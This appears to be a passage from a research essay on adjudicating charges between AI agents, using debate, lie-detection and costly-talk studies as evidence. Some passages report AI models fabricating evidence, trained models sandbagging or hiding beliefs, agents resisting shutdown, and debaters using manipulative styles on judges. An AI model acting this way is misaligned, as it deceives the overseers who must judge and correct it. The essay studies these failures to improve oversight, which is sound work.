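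Suppose the officer wants to know how much the accused overcharged, and hears only the informant. Each extra unit of exaggeration raises her figure by one unit, and the cost of that extra unit equals the exaggeration so far. The informant therefore stops at 1. The officer knows this, subtracts 1 and gets the right answer. If she hears both agents and averages their reports, an extra unit moves her figure by only half a unit. The informant then overstates by ½, the accused understates by ½, and the average is right. She learns the truth either way, but hearing both agents cuts the total cost of the lying from ½ to ¼.

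Letting the accused respond to the informant's report can do even better. Emons and Fluet find an equilibrium in which both report the truth, because the accused would answer any exaggeration with one of its own. But the equilibrium in which each side shades its report by ½ still exists, and they concede it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest one.

This is encouraging, but the officer can correct for the lies only because she knows how much each agent loses by lying. She also needs both agents to take part. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) finds that when the parties may stay silent, they never both testify in equilibrium. If the accused can decline to answer, it may stay silent because of what it would lose by answering, not because it is guilty.

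A verdict of guilty or not guilty is also harder to get right than a number. In *Competition in costly talk*, Vaccari (2023) studies two informed parties with opposed interests who report to a decision maker with only two options. Each party can misreport, but bears a cost for doing so. In the more robust equilibria, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the decision maker can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a known amount. She learns the truth only some of the time, and the parties sometimes persuade her of the wrong thing. If the cost of a lie rises steeply with its size, as in Emons and Fluet's model, large lies are more likely than small ones in Vaccari's symmetric case, because a small lie would cost less but wouldn't change the decision.

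When the parties lose nothing by lying and their interests conflict, nothing they say is informative. This is roughly true of the chat room. A language model can write a false account of a conversation as easily as a true one, and making the account longer or more detailed takes very little extra effort. The officer should therefore learn almost nothing from hearing the informant describe the deal and the accused deny it, however well they argue. Lying becomes difficult or risky only if the account has to fit records that the agents don't control, or if somebody punishes them for lies that come to light.

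An innocent agent may be able to defend itself with evidence that could be forged, as long as that evidence would cost a guilty agent more to produce. In Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, the cost of producing evidence depends on how the agent behaved, and evidence that nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even where it exists. The hospital group could ask every bidder to record its reasons for each bid when it submits the bid. An honest agent already has reasons and can write them down with almost no effort, while an agent in a price-fixing deal has to invent reasons that will still match its fuel invoices months later. These records don't prove that the accused never made a deal, but they give an innocent agent some evidence to offer.

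### When does a false charge pay?

Suppose that an upheld charge pays the informant 10 and that getting caught in a lie costs it 40. Write *q* for the probability that a false charge succeeds, and assume for now that every false charge that fails is exposed. The expected payoff from lying is

10*q* − 40(1 − *q*) = 50*q* − 40.

This is positive only if *q* is above 80%. With a reward *G* and a penalty *L*, lying has a positive expected value when *q* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

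The 80% figure is too reassuring, because many charges fail without anyone showing that they were lies. The officer may dismiss a charge for lack of evidence or leave it undecided, and then the informant neither gains nor loses anything. If the officer upholds a false charge with probability *u* and exposes it with probability *e*, lying has a positive expected payoff when 10*u* is greater than 40*e*, that is, when success is more than four times as likely as exposure. A story about an unlogged chat room might succeed 20% of the time and be exposed 2% of the time. Its expected payoff is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the lie is worth telling even though it usually fails. The informant can make exposure even less likely by keeping the story vague.

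Raising the penalty helps only if the officer can tell true charges from false ones. An honest informant also risks the penalty if she may mistake its charge for a lie. Suppose she penalises every charge that fails, and 90% of true charges and 50% of false ones succeed. With a reward of 10, any penalty between 10 and 90 deters liars without silencing honest informants. If the success rates are 70% and 60%, the penalty has to be between 15 and about 23, and a company is unlikely to know the rates well enough to set it in that range. If false charges succeed more often than true ones, no penalty can deter liars without also silencing honest informants.

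The company may also misjudge how much the informant stands to gain. If the accused's ban would win the informant's firm contracts worth 90, the informant's total gain is 100, and a lie with at least a 29% chance of success is profitable. Constant-sum payoffs can also encourage lying. If a conviction costs the accused 40, the informant gains 40, and a false charge is profitable whenever it is more likely to succeed than to be exposed.

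Emons and Fluet mention a harsher rule, under which the judge accepts the parties' reports if they agree and punishes both heavily if they don't. They leave it out of their model because perjury cases are rare and slanted testimony is common. In a hearing, the rule would also punish every innocent agent that denied a false charge. And no penalty deters an informant that doesn't weigh gains and losses, which the model that sent the Philadelphia tip seems not to have done.

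### When the judge can't hear everything

The officer has limited time, and an agent may be able to win by using it up. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a simple model called feature debate. The world consists of a list of facts, called features, and the question is about some function of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for *N* rounds. The judge can check a feature, so the debaters don't lie about any. At the end, she works out the expected answer given the revealed features. Each debater does better the closer its own answer is to hers and the further its opponent's answer is from hers.

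Such a debate reaches the truth if the answer depends on no more than *N* features. Suppose the question is whether the accused and C were both connected to the chat room at 14:05 on 2 March. This depends on two connection records, so two rounds are enough. Either debater can reveal both records without help, and neither can gain by giving a false answer.

Debate can go badly wrong if there are more relevant features than rounds. Suppose a judge must decide whether all ten of the accused's messages to C were innocent, and starts by giving each message a 50% chance of being innocent. In fact, all ten were. In a three-round debate, the accused reveals three innocent messages and the informant reveals three irrelevant facts. Seven messages remain, so the judge puts the probability that all ten were innocent at (½)⁷, or less than 1%. Yet if the accused had been guilty, the informant could have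 proved it by revealing one message.

The 50% makes the arithmetic easy, but the problem remains with more realistic numbers. If there are a hundred messages, each 99% likely to be innocent, the judge starts with a 37% probability that all of them are innocent, and that probability is still below 38% after the judge sees three innocent ones.

The judge in this model takes evidence at face value and doesn't ask why a debater chose it. A more suspicious judge would notice that the informant knew about all ten messages and never showed her a guilty one, and she could conclude that there wasn't one. An officer can apply the same reasoning by asking the informant to name the worst message and counting it against the accusation if it can't. This works well when the informant has seen everything, but less well when it has seen only a few messages or says that the deal took place where nobody kept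 a record.

The limit on time also hurts an agent whose evidence comes in small pieces. Suppose the officer starts at even odds, one suspicious message multiplies the odds of a deal by 16, and each of eight competitive bids halves them. All the evidence together gives odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. In a two-round debate, however, the informant shows the message and the accused has time for only two bids. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the officer thinks a deal is 80% likely. More rounds would help, and so would letting the accused make one claim about all eight bids, which the informant could attack by naming an exception. Kovařík and Carey leave broad claims like this out of feature debate, but consider them critical to making debate work.

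A debater can also waste time deliberately by raising one fact after another that looks damaging until its opponent explains it. For example, an informant could mention that the accused changed its login on 2 March, and the accused would have to spend a round showing that every bidder had to change its login that day. If an oddity takes one round to raise and several to explain, the honest side can run out of rounds first.

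In some debates, each new fact reverses the judge's view, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of speaking affects the result. If the order matters a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. An officer could run this check with two fresh copies of the judge model. Passing it doesn't prove much, because in the example with ten messages the order makes no difference and the verdict is still wrong.

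### Flaws that nobody can find

In the cases so far, both debaters have known everything relevant. Barnes and colleagues realised during their physics debates that a false argument can be too long or confusing for either debater to find the mistake. They later called such arguments "obfuscated arguments". The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step fails.

For example, some quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose that such a test has shown this for a number too large for either debater to factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it attacks the claim about the lower half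 and the only factor is in the upper half, it loses that round. If it guesses correctly, the dishonest debater splits that half again.

The stepwise protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this by requiring steps that the opponent can rerun, but not every charge comes in that form. Suppose the informant submits a thousand-step statistical analysis concluding that only a deal can explain the accused's bids. An innocent accused knows from its own notes how it set its prices, so it knows the analysis is wrong somewhere. If one step is wrong and the accused has to pick a step at random to challenge, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the error. When the challenge fails, the officer sees the same thing she would see if the analysis were sound. A guilty accused could mislead her in the same way with an equally complicated pricing model.

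### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Guan and Hou (2026) describe how it works in *When Debate Fails*. One agent, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover picks the smaller claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong and breaks that down in turn. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a reliable checker to settle. The prover earns its reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

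The estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. In the thousand-step analysis, it can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right, and if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. If the prover picks a sound step to examine, the estimator loses almost nothing for its 99.9% estimate, whereas picking the flawed step would expose the prover's own mistake. In theory, a prover with a false claim then loses on average against an estimator with accurate probabilities, and a prover with a true and well-built argument gains.

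The requirements for a well-built argument cause trouble for an accused agent. One assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not have a large effect on the main one. The thousand-step analysis fails this condition even if every step is right, because the estimator can lower the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37% by doubting each step very slightly. A claim that none of a thousand messages proposed a deal has the same structure. If each message is 99.99% likely to contain no proposal, the claim has a 90% chance of being true, but at 99.9% the chance falls to 37%. An innocent agent that has to prove it never made a deal is therefore likely to have an argument that the protocol doesn't protect. An informant with a true charge may do better, because it can rely on two or three records, each strong enough by itself.

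The argument must also break down, in a manageable number of steps, into claims that the checker can settle. The accused can do this for its logged messages, but it can't reduce "I proposed nothing in the chat room" to anything the officer can look up. The informant's account of the same conversation has the same weakness, which is another reason to give the informant the prover's job, with its burden of proof.

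The last assumption is that the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover's strategy, which requires accurate probabilities. To learn how often a message like "400 is the floor this week" means a deal, the estimator needs many similar cases with known answers, and a company may have very few. The accused shouldn't be the estimator. Guan and Hou describe the estimator as a trusted agent, and a guilty accused would have an incentive to give low probabilities to any of the informant's claims that nobody can check. A trusted model could set the probabilities instead, while the accused tells it which claims to doubt and why.

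Guan and Hou also tried to train language models to play the game, using multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The prover and the estimator were copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, very small by current standards, and stronger models acted as the checker. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth round.

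Neither agent learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from a version with three billion parameters, the estimator put nearly every claim close to 50%, even though it was given the passage. A version with eight billion parameters took four days to train and did no better.

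Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions break down when language models learn the game through training, for structural reasons and not just because of scale. Their experiment clearly shows the breakdown, but it doesn't fully support their explanation. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the game's incentives would affect a prover that did learn. They list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and say that the results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

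The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to the right answers, partly because the checker judged the final claims unreliably. This problem would probably be worse in a hearing. Those claims were about a passage of text that anyone could read, but if a dispute depends on what the accused said in an unlogged chat room, the checker has no text to consult.

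## Does questioning expose a fabricated charge?

Questions can expose an invented charge only if the answers conflict with something, such as a record, an earlier answer or a fact the judge can work out. Researchers have measured how often this happens when judges decide whether a claim about Greek mythology or a piece of code is right, but not when they decide whether one agent did what another accuses it of. A judge can examine a piece of code but can't go back to a conversation in an unlogged chat room. The results are therefore more informative about charges that leave something to check.

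### Early experiments

The first experiments, from 2023, used models that are now far behind, so they are mainly of historical interest. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrowed its method from the courtroom. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, asks about it, can follow up for up to five turns, and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner can't look anything up. In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee says Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim.

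In one version, ChatGPT played both examiner and examinee, examining each claim three times and deciding by majority vote. This caught 76–84% of the false claims, depending on the set of questions, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were false. Specific questions worked much better than simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure, which caught only 18–36%.

Most of the gain that Cohen and colleagues credit to follow-up questions probably came from repeating the examination. GPT-3's score on one set of questions fell from 78 to 68 without follow-up questions, but the 78 came from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5.

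In another test, the models were asked for deliberately false answers, which is closer to a fabricated charge. ChatGPT rejected 87–99% of these by majority vote. But a high score was easy to get, because every claim was false and reaching no conclusion counted as a rejection. An examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The examinee also had no reason to protect its lie, since it was told to give a false answer and then, apparently, just to answer questions about it.

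The failures are more relevant to a hearing. In about 80% of the cases Cohen and colleagues reviewed in which the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given it more false information. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. That describes a cube, and an octahedron has six corners. The answers agreed with each other, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. A lying informant can deliberately give consistent answers by preparing its story.

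*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the judge had some evidence that nobody could forge. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They read a science fiction story that the judge couldn't see, and each argued for a different answer to a question about it. They could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge knew the words were in the story. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to end the debate.

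Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which the consultant has no opponent. They could ask questions in both, so questioning can't explain the ten-point difference. Questioning alone often failed. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

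Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious one. This sometimes hurt the honest side, because honest debaters misread the story and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed likely to help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. An innocent accused agent that gets its fuel costs wrong could likewise lose credibility about the chat room.

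Replacing the human debaters with GPT-4 removed the benefit of debate. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse at deceiving judges, who were wrong 13% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 40% of the time when a human consultant did. These results show that an opponent has to be competent to be useful, but they are weak evidence of how today's agents would perform, because current models are far better at both debating and deceiving.

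### When a critic objects

Most debate experiments assign each agent a side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one agent instead decides whether to object, much as an informant decides whether to bring a charge. One agent, the proposer, solves a problem. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone.

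The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. Elasky and colleagues knew the right verdict because they could run the programs on hidden tests and compare the grids with the correct ones.

Each judge's score was the average of its performance on correct solutions and its performance on incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings of agents and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Plain accuracy rose less in those three pairings, by 8 to 11 points.

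| Agents and their judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Debates with a false objection | Share of objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 3.5% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 3.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 10.7% | 33% |

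Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later speeches changed few verdicts in the successful pairings. In an early trial, letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no significant difference. This trial is one of the few direct tests of a judge's questions, and it suggests that such questions may add little when the judge can already see the disputed solution.

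In all three successful pairings, debate made judges less likely to approve a wrong solution. With the larger Qwen models, such approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of verdicts, while rejections of correct solutions stayed at about 3.5%. If a wrong solution corresponds to a guilty agent, the critic helped the judge catch more guilty agents without convicting more innocent ones.

### What the judge did with the objection

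Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of treating it as testimony to summarise.

One successful debate concerned a program that was supposed to build a tree, a diagram of branching nodes, with a given total for the sizes of its branches. Without a critic, the judge approved the program after finding that it worked on the examples in the problem statement. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree, which gave the judge something specific to test. The judge worked out that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, asked for one with a total of 3, and found that the program accepted the request.

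In another case, the critic correctly told the judge, the smaller gpt-oss model, that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence. This judge checked the solution in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts, but in only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. Having a critic seems to have made it do less checking of its own.

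The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Another model, Claude Opus, decided whether each judge had checked the solution, and no human reviewed its labels. The size of the benefit also varied with the judge and the instructions. The larger Qwen pairing gained 14.0 points in the original setup, 7.3 with simpler instructions, and 3.3 with the original instructions and a stronger judge.

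*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the gap is probably because the problems critics get wrong are harder. Even so, Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably just accepting the critic's view without checking it much of the time.

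This weakens the paper's account of a judge that checks each objection. A judge that copies a reliable critic will score well and may look careful, but it does not protect an accused agent from an unreliable critic. The company should therefore test its judge separately on false charges, because a good average score can hide poor performance on them.

### How often did critics object falsely?

Elasky and colleagues call every objection to a correct solution fabricated, although some were presumably honest mistakes. Such objections occurred in 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0–10.7% of the programming debates. These rates look low because critics agreed with most solutions. The last column of the table gives the share of charges that were false, which is what an officer who has just received a charge needs to know. That share was a third for the weakest Qwen critic. The puzzle figures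 are very uncertain because they rest on one false objection for Gemini and two for Opus.

Most of the false programming objections that Elasky and colleagues reviewed relied on an invented account of what the program did. In one, the critic traced a correct program but left out the instruction that lowered a counter, and so reported the wrong result. The proposer pointed out the missing instruction, and the critic repeated its account. In one of the rare false puzzle objections, the critic worked out the correct grid but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row, and the critic insisted that its reading was right.

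An objection like this can rest on invented evidence even if the critic believes it, so it counts as a fabricated charge in the sense used here. The critic didn't withdraw the objection when corrected. But anyone who ran the program or looked at the row could see that the critic was wrong, and an officer should do one of those checks before asking either agent another question.

Judges invent evidence too. In one debate, both agents correctly agreed that a program worked, and the judge overruled them, citing a bug that a line of the program specifically prevented. The judge's instructions required it to check the solution itself and to produce a failing example before rejecting it, which seems to have encouraged it to make one up. A model judge that is told to verify things therefore also needs a way to run the program or retrieve the record, and it should have to show the result.

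Real informants may bring false charges more often than these critics did. A critic lost if it objected to a solution that the judge then approved, and it could win by agreeing, so it had little reason to attack good work. A commenter on the post objected that this wasn't adversarial debate and looked more like a grading system with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial, and they plan to train agents both in this game and in one where the agents have opposed interests.

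### Fake evidence and exact quotations

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied debates in which two models argued assigned sides over whether another model's answer contained an error, and a judge decided. Some debates did much worse than a single model. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82 out of 100 at finding errors, on a scale that gives extra weight to catching them. When it debated DeepSeek-R1 and another copy of GPT-4o mini judged, the score fell to 25.

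Debaters in the transcripts used what Chen and colleagues call fake evidence. They misrepresented the requirements the answer had to meet, then attacked or defended the answer on that basis. They also made overconfident claims, such as calling a sound answer "fundamentally flawed", which raises the separate problem of judges being swayed by rhetoric.

The remedy requires each debater to quote the text it relies on, and a program reports to the judge whether the quotation matches exactly. The debaters must also state how confident they are and name a possible weakness in their own argument. Most importantly, they are instructed to look for the truth together and accept good points from the other side. With the same two models, the score returned to 82. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, it reached 86, a few points better than either model alone.

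The quotation check contributed almost nothing to this improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed it from one of the better pairings, the average score fell from 86.20 to 86.15. Removing the confidence statements and the self-criticism as well lowered the score only to 85.58. Most of the improvement seems to have come from telling the debaters to cooperate, and a hearing can't rely on that. An accused agent that faces shutdown has a strong reason to ignore such an instruction, and so does an informant that wants the accused shut down.

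Exact matching probably helped so little because the judge could already read the whole text. In Michael and colleagues' debates the judge couldn't, so a certified quotation provided evidence that was otherwise unavailable. Exact matching also can't detect when a debater quotes a requirement perfectly and then misstates what it means. In the bidding case, "400 is the floor this week" matches the platform's record word for word, but the agents still disagree about its meaning. The check would be more useful against an informant that made up the message or changed "350" to "400".

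### When a few checks are worse than none

If a judge can check only a few claims, a poor choice of which to check can mislead her. In one small experiment, two copies of a Llama model debated 106 questions about invented countries. Both had read a description of the country, and one argued for a wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the description, but could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement.

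When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With a smaller, weaker judge, the dishonest debater's share also rose, from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two. The stronger judge made no mistakes in a small subset of debates where it had twenty checks.

Some of the harm came from how the judge worded its questions. In one case, it asked whether the description said that one side had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that the side had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the checking model should have replied that the text didn't address the question. Instead it replied "no", which counted against the honest debater. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its argument.

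The first problem is partly a fault in the checking model, and a better model might avoid it. The second could easily arise in a hearing. In the bidding case, the connection records show that the informant and the accused were both in the chat room. The records don't confirm the deal, though they may seem to, because an informant that was in the room would know who else was there and, if it were lying, would build its story around that.

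A check changes the odds of guilt by a factor of

*P*(result if the charge is true) / *P*(result if the informant invented it).

The connection record will almost certainly match whether the account is true or invented, so the factor is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. Suppose the informant also says that C objected to £400 because of a toll increase, and the officer finds that the highway authority had emailed only C's firm about the toll that morning. If a true account would include this detail half the time and an invented one 2% of the time, the finding multiplies the odds that the account is true by 25. Before each check, the officer should consider how a liar could have known the answer.

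Records can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tests. One task asked for a series covering the ten days from 1 to 10 January inclusive, but the test accepted only nine. A critic could truthfully say that a correct program failed the test. Similarly, if a server's clock is an hour off, an informant could use its records to accuse another agent of sending a message before it had permission. The officer needs to be able to check the record as well as question the agents.

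### Asking an agent whether it lied

If no record can settle a charge, the officer might try to detect the lie itself. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests four methods, two of which use follow-up questions. In one, the questioner asks the model whether it lied in its last message and examines its internal activity as it answers yes or no, which matters more than the answer. In the other, the questioner asks fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer.

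Asking a model about its lie and asking it unrelated questions both detect lying fairly well when a prompt tells the model to lie. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. Cooney and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On two recent Qwen models, questions about the lie scored 0.81 and unrelated questions scored 0.85.

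The researchers then trained thirteen versions of those Qwen models to hide something. One assumed that the user was female and used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. On these models, questions about the lie scored 0.65, while the unrelated questions scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

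A different method had a model read the suspect's written reasoning, and it scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It would probably do worse in a hearing, because Cooney and colleagues selected training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning and didn't tell the models to hide it there. They conclude that no current detector supports confident claims about what a model believes.

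An officer would find even 0.82 hard to use. If one charge in five is invented, a detector that catches 82% of invented charges and wrongly flags 18% of honest ones would flag 164 invented charges and 144 honest ones out of 1,000, so just over half of the flagged charges would be invented. At 0.65, catching 65% of invented charges and wrongly flagging 35% of honest ones, it would flag 130 invented charges and 280 honest ones.

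*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests a simpler form of questioning. The researchers add a question about whether the model responded truthfully, fill in the answer "Yes", and then run their detector. This made little difference overall. On separate tests, it improved some Llama results and made the Qwen results slightly or moderately worse. The model never answers the question in its own words, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a judge asked it.

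Measuring internal activity also requires access to the model's workings, which a transport firm may not give to a customer. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag an informant that makes up a conversation and takes it for a memory.

### What could expose the invention?

The officer can save time by asking what evidence would look different if the informant had made up its charge. For example, a connection log might show that the accused left the chat room before it supposedly proposed £400. An informant that has seen the log will avoid contradicting it, so the officer should hear the informant's account before she reveals which records she has.

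Other inventions contradict no record, but the officer can expose them by questioning copies of the informant separately and comparing their answers. Suppose she asks two copies five questions about the conversation, each with four plausible answers. If the conversation never happened and the copies choose at random, the chance that they agree on all five is (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%. But copies of one model tend to make up the same things. If each copy gives the most obvious answer 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, they agree on one question about 65% of the time and on all five about 12% of the time. Questions without an obvious answer, such as who left first or which agent asked for the figure to be repeated, therefore work best.

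The officer can also ask about things the informant's notes leave out, but a careful copy will say it doesn't know, and so will an honest copy with incomplete notes. Disagreement is also weak evidence of a lie when both copies had to guess. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found that in 45% of the reviewed cases where the examiner wrongly rejected a true claim, the examinee had answered one of its questions wrongly.

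Questioning cannot expose some fabricated charges. Suppose the informant makes up a short, ordinary conversation in the unlogged chat room and writes it into its notes. The story fits every record, and every copy that reads the notes repeats it. A true account would produce the same answers, so the factor for each question is 1. If the officer thought the charge was 30% likely to be true before the hearing, she should still think so after a hundred questions.

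No experiment has shown that questioning can expose a fabricated charge of this kind, and there is little reason to expect it to. Without other evidence, an honest informant also can't show that its account is better than an invented one.

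## Does the judge follow the truth or the better speaker?

When no record can settle a charge, the verdict depends on how the judge responds to two persuasive agents. The early evidence was encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. The researchers measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often judges chose its answer, whether or not it was correct. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

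Making both agents more persuasive helps the judge only if the honest side improves more, because persuasiveness also helps an agent defend a wrong answer. Suppose the judge picks the right answer 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. If practice makes both sides twice as convincing, the odds stay the same. If it makes the honest side three times as convincing and the dishonest side only twice, the odds rise to 21 to 6, or about 78%. In a debate about a story, the honest side probably does improve more, because an honest debater gets better at finding the passage that settles the question, and the other side usually has no such passage to find.

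Having an opponent seems to matter too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves. Training the debaters to win made model judges more accurate, but training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not.

Debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters could, a condition that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that debate in this condition did little better than asking the judge directly, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In other experiments, on school mathematics problems, judges didn't become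 more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Elasky and colleagues found gains without hidden information, but only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The bidding case resembles the favourable situation in one respect, because the officer knows less than either agent. But neither the informant nor the accused has a text of the chat room conversation, whereas Khan and colleagues' debaters were arguing about a text that existed.

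### Can a manipulative style change the verdict?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied debates that were more like a hearing, because the agents argued over who had committed an offence. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI agent accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty. Each agent made three speeches, in which it set out the facts, made its accusation and answered the other side. The agents could interpret the facts as they liked but were instructed not to invent any. A person who hadn't read the story then chose between the two suspects, and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly.

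In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgement: anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information), verbosity, logical fallacies or professional jargon. An informant using jargon might describe "400 is the floor this week" as "a contemporaneous instrument of horizontal price coordination", which adds no evidence but sounds like somebody who knows competition law. Liu and colleagues gave the style to the agent accusing the culprit in half of these debates and to its opponent in the other half, so they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

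Across 369 people, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Under Liu and colleagues' definition of the shift, this means a side's chance of winning was about 17 points higher when it used a style than when its opponent did. Estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, so the experiment gives good evidence that manipulation can work but little evidence about which kind works best.

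The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues regenerated each manipulated debate until at least one of six language models switched to the manipulative side and none switched away, and only then showed it to anyone. The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because they rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's rebuttal answering the plain version. In a hearing, the accused could point out that the "contemporaneous instrument" is a chat message. On the other hand, these agents were only following a prompt, and agents that had learned from thousands of verdicts might manipulate people much more effectively.

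Liu and colleagues' judges found the culprit only about half the time, roughly what they would have managed by guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the agent accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore sided with the first speaker 59% of the time when it was wrong, only about four points less often than when it was right. These figures may exaggerate the advantage of speaking first. There were only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of each, so the first speakers may just have had the easier suspects to accuse. The experiment doesn't show that debate made people less accurate, because the choice of such a suspicious-looking innocent made the task hard and nobody judged a case after hearing only one side.

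Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation after the verdict, and people who have just decided against an agent may be more willing to call it manipulative, so the difference doesn't show that a warning would protect the officer.

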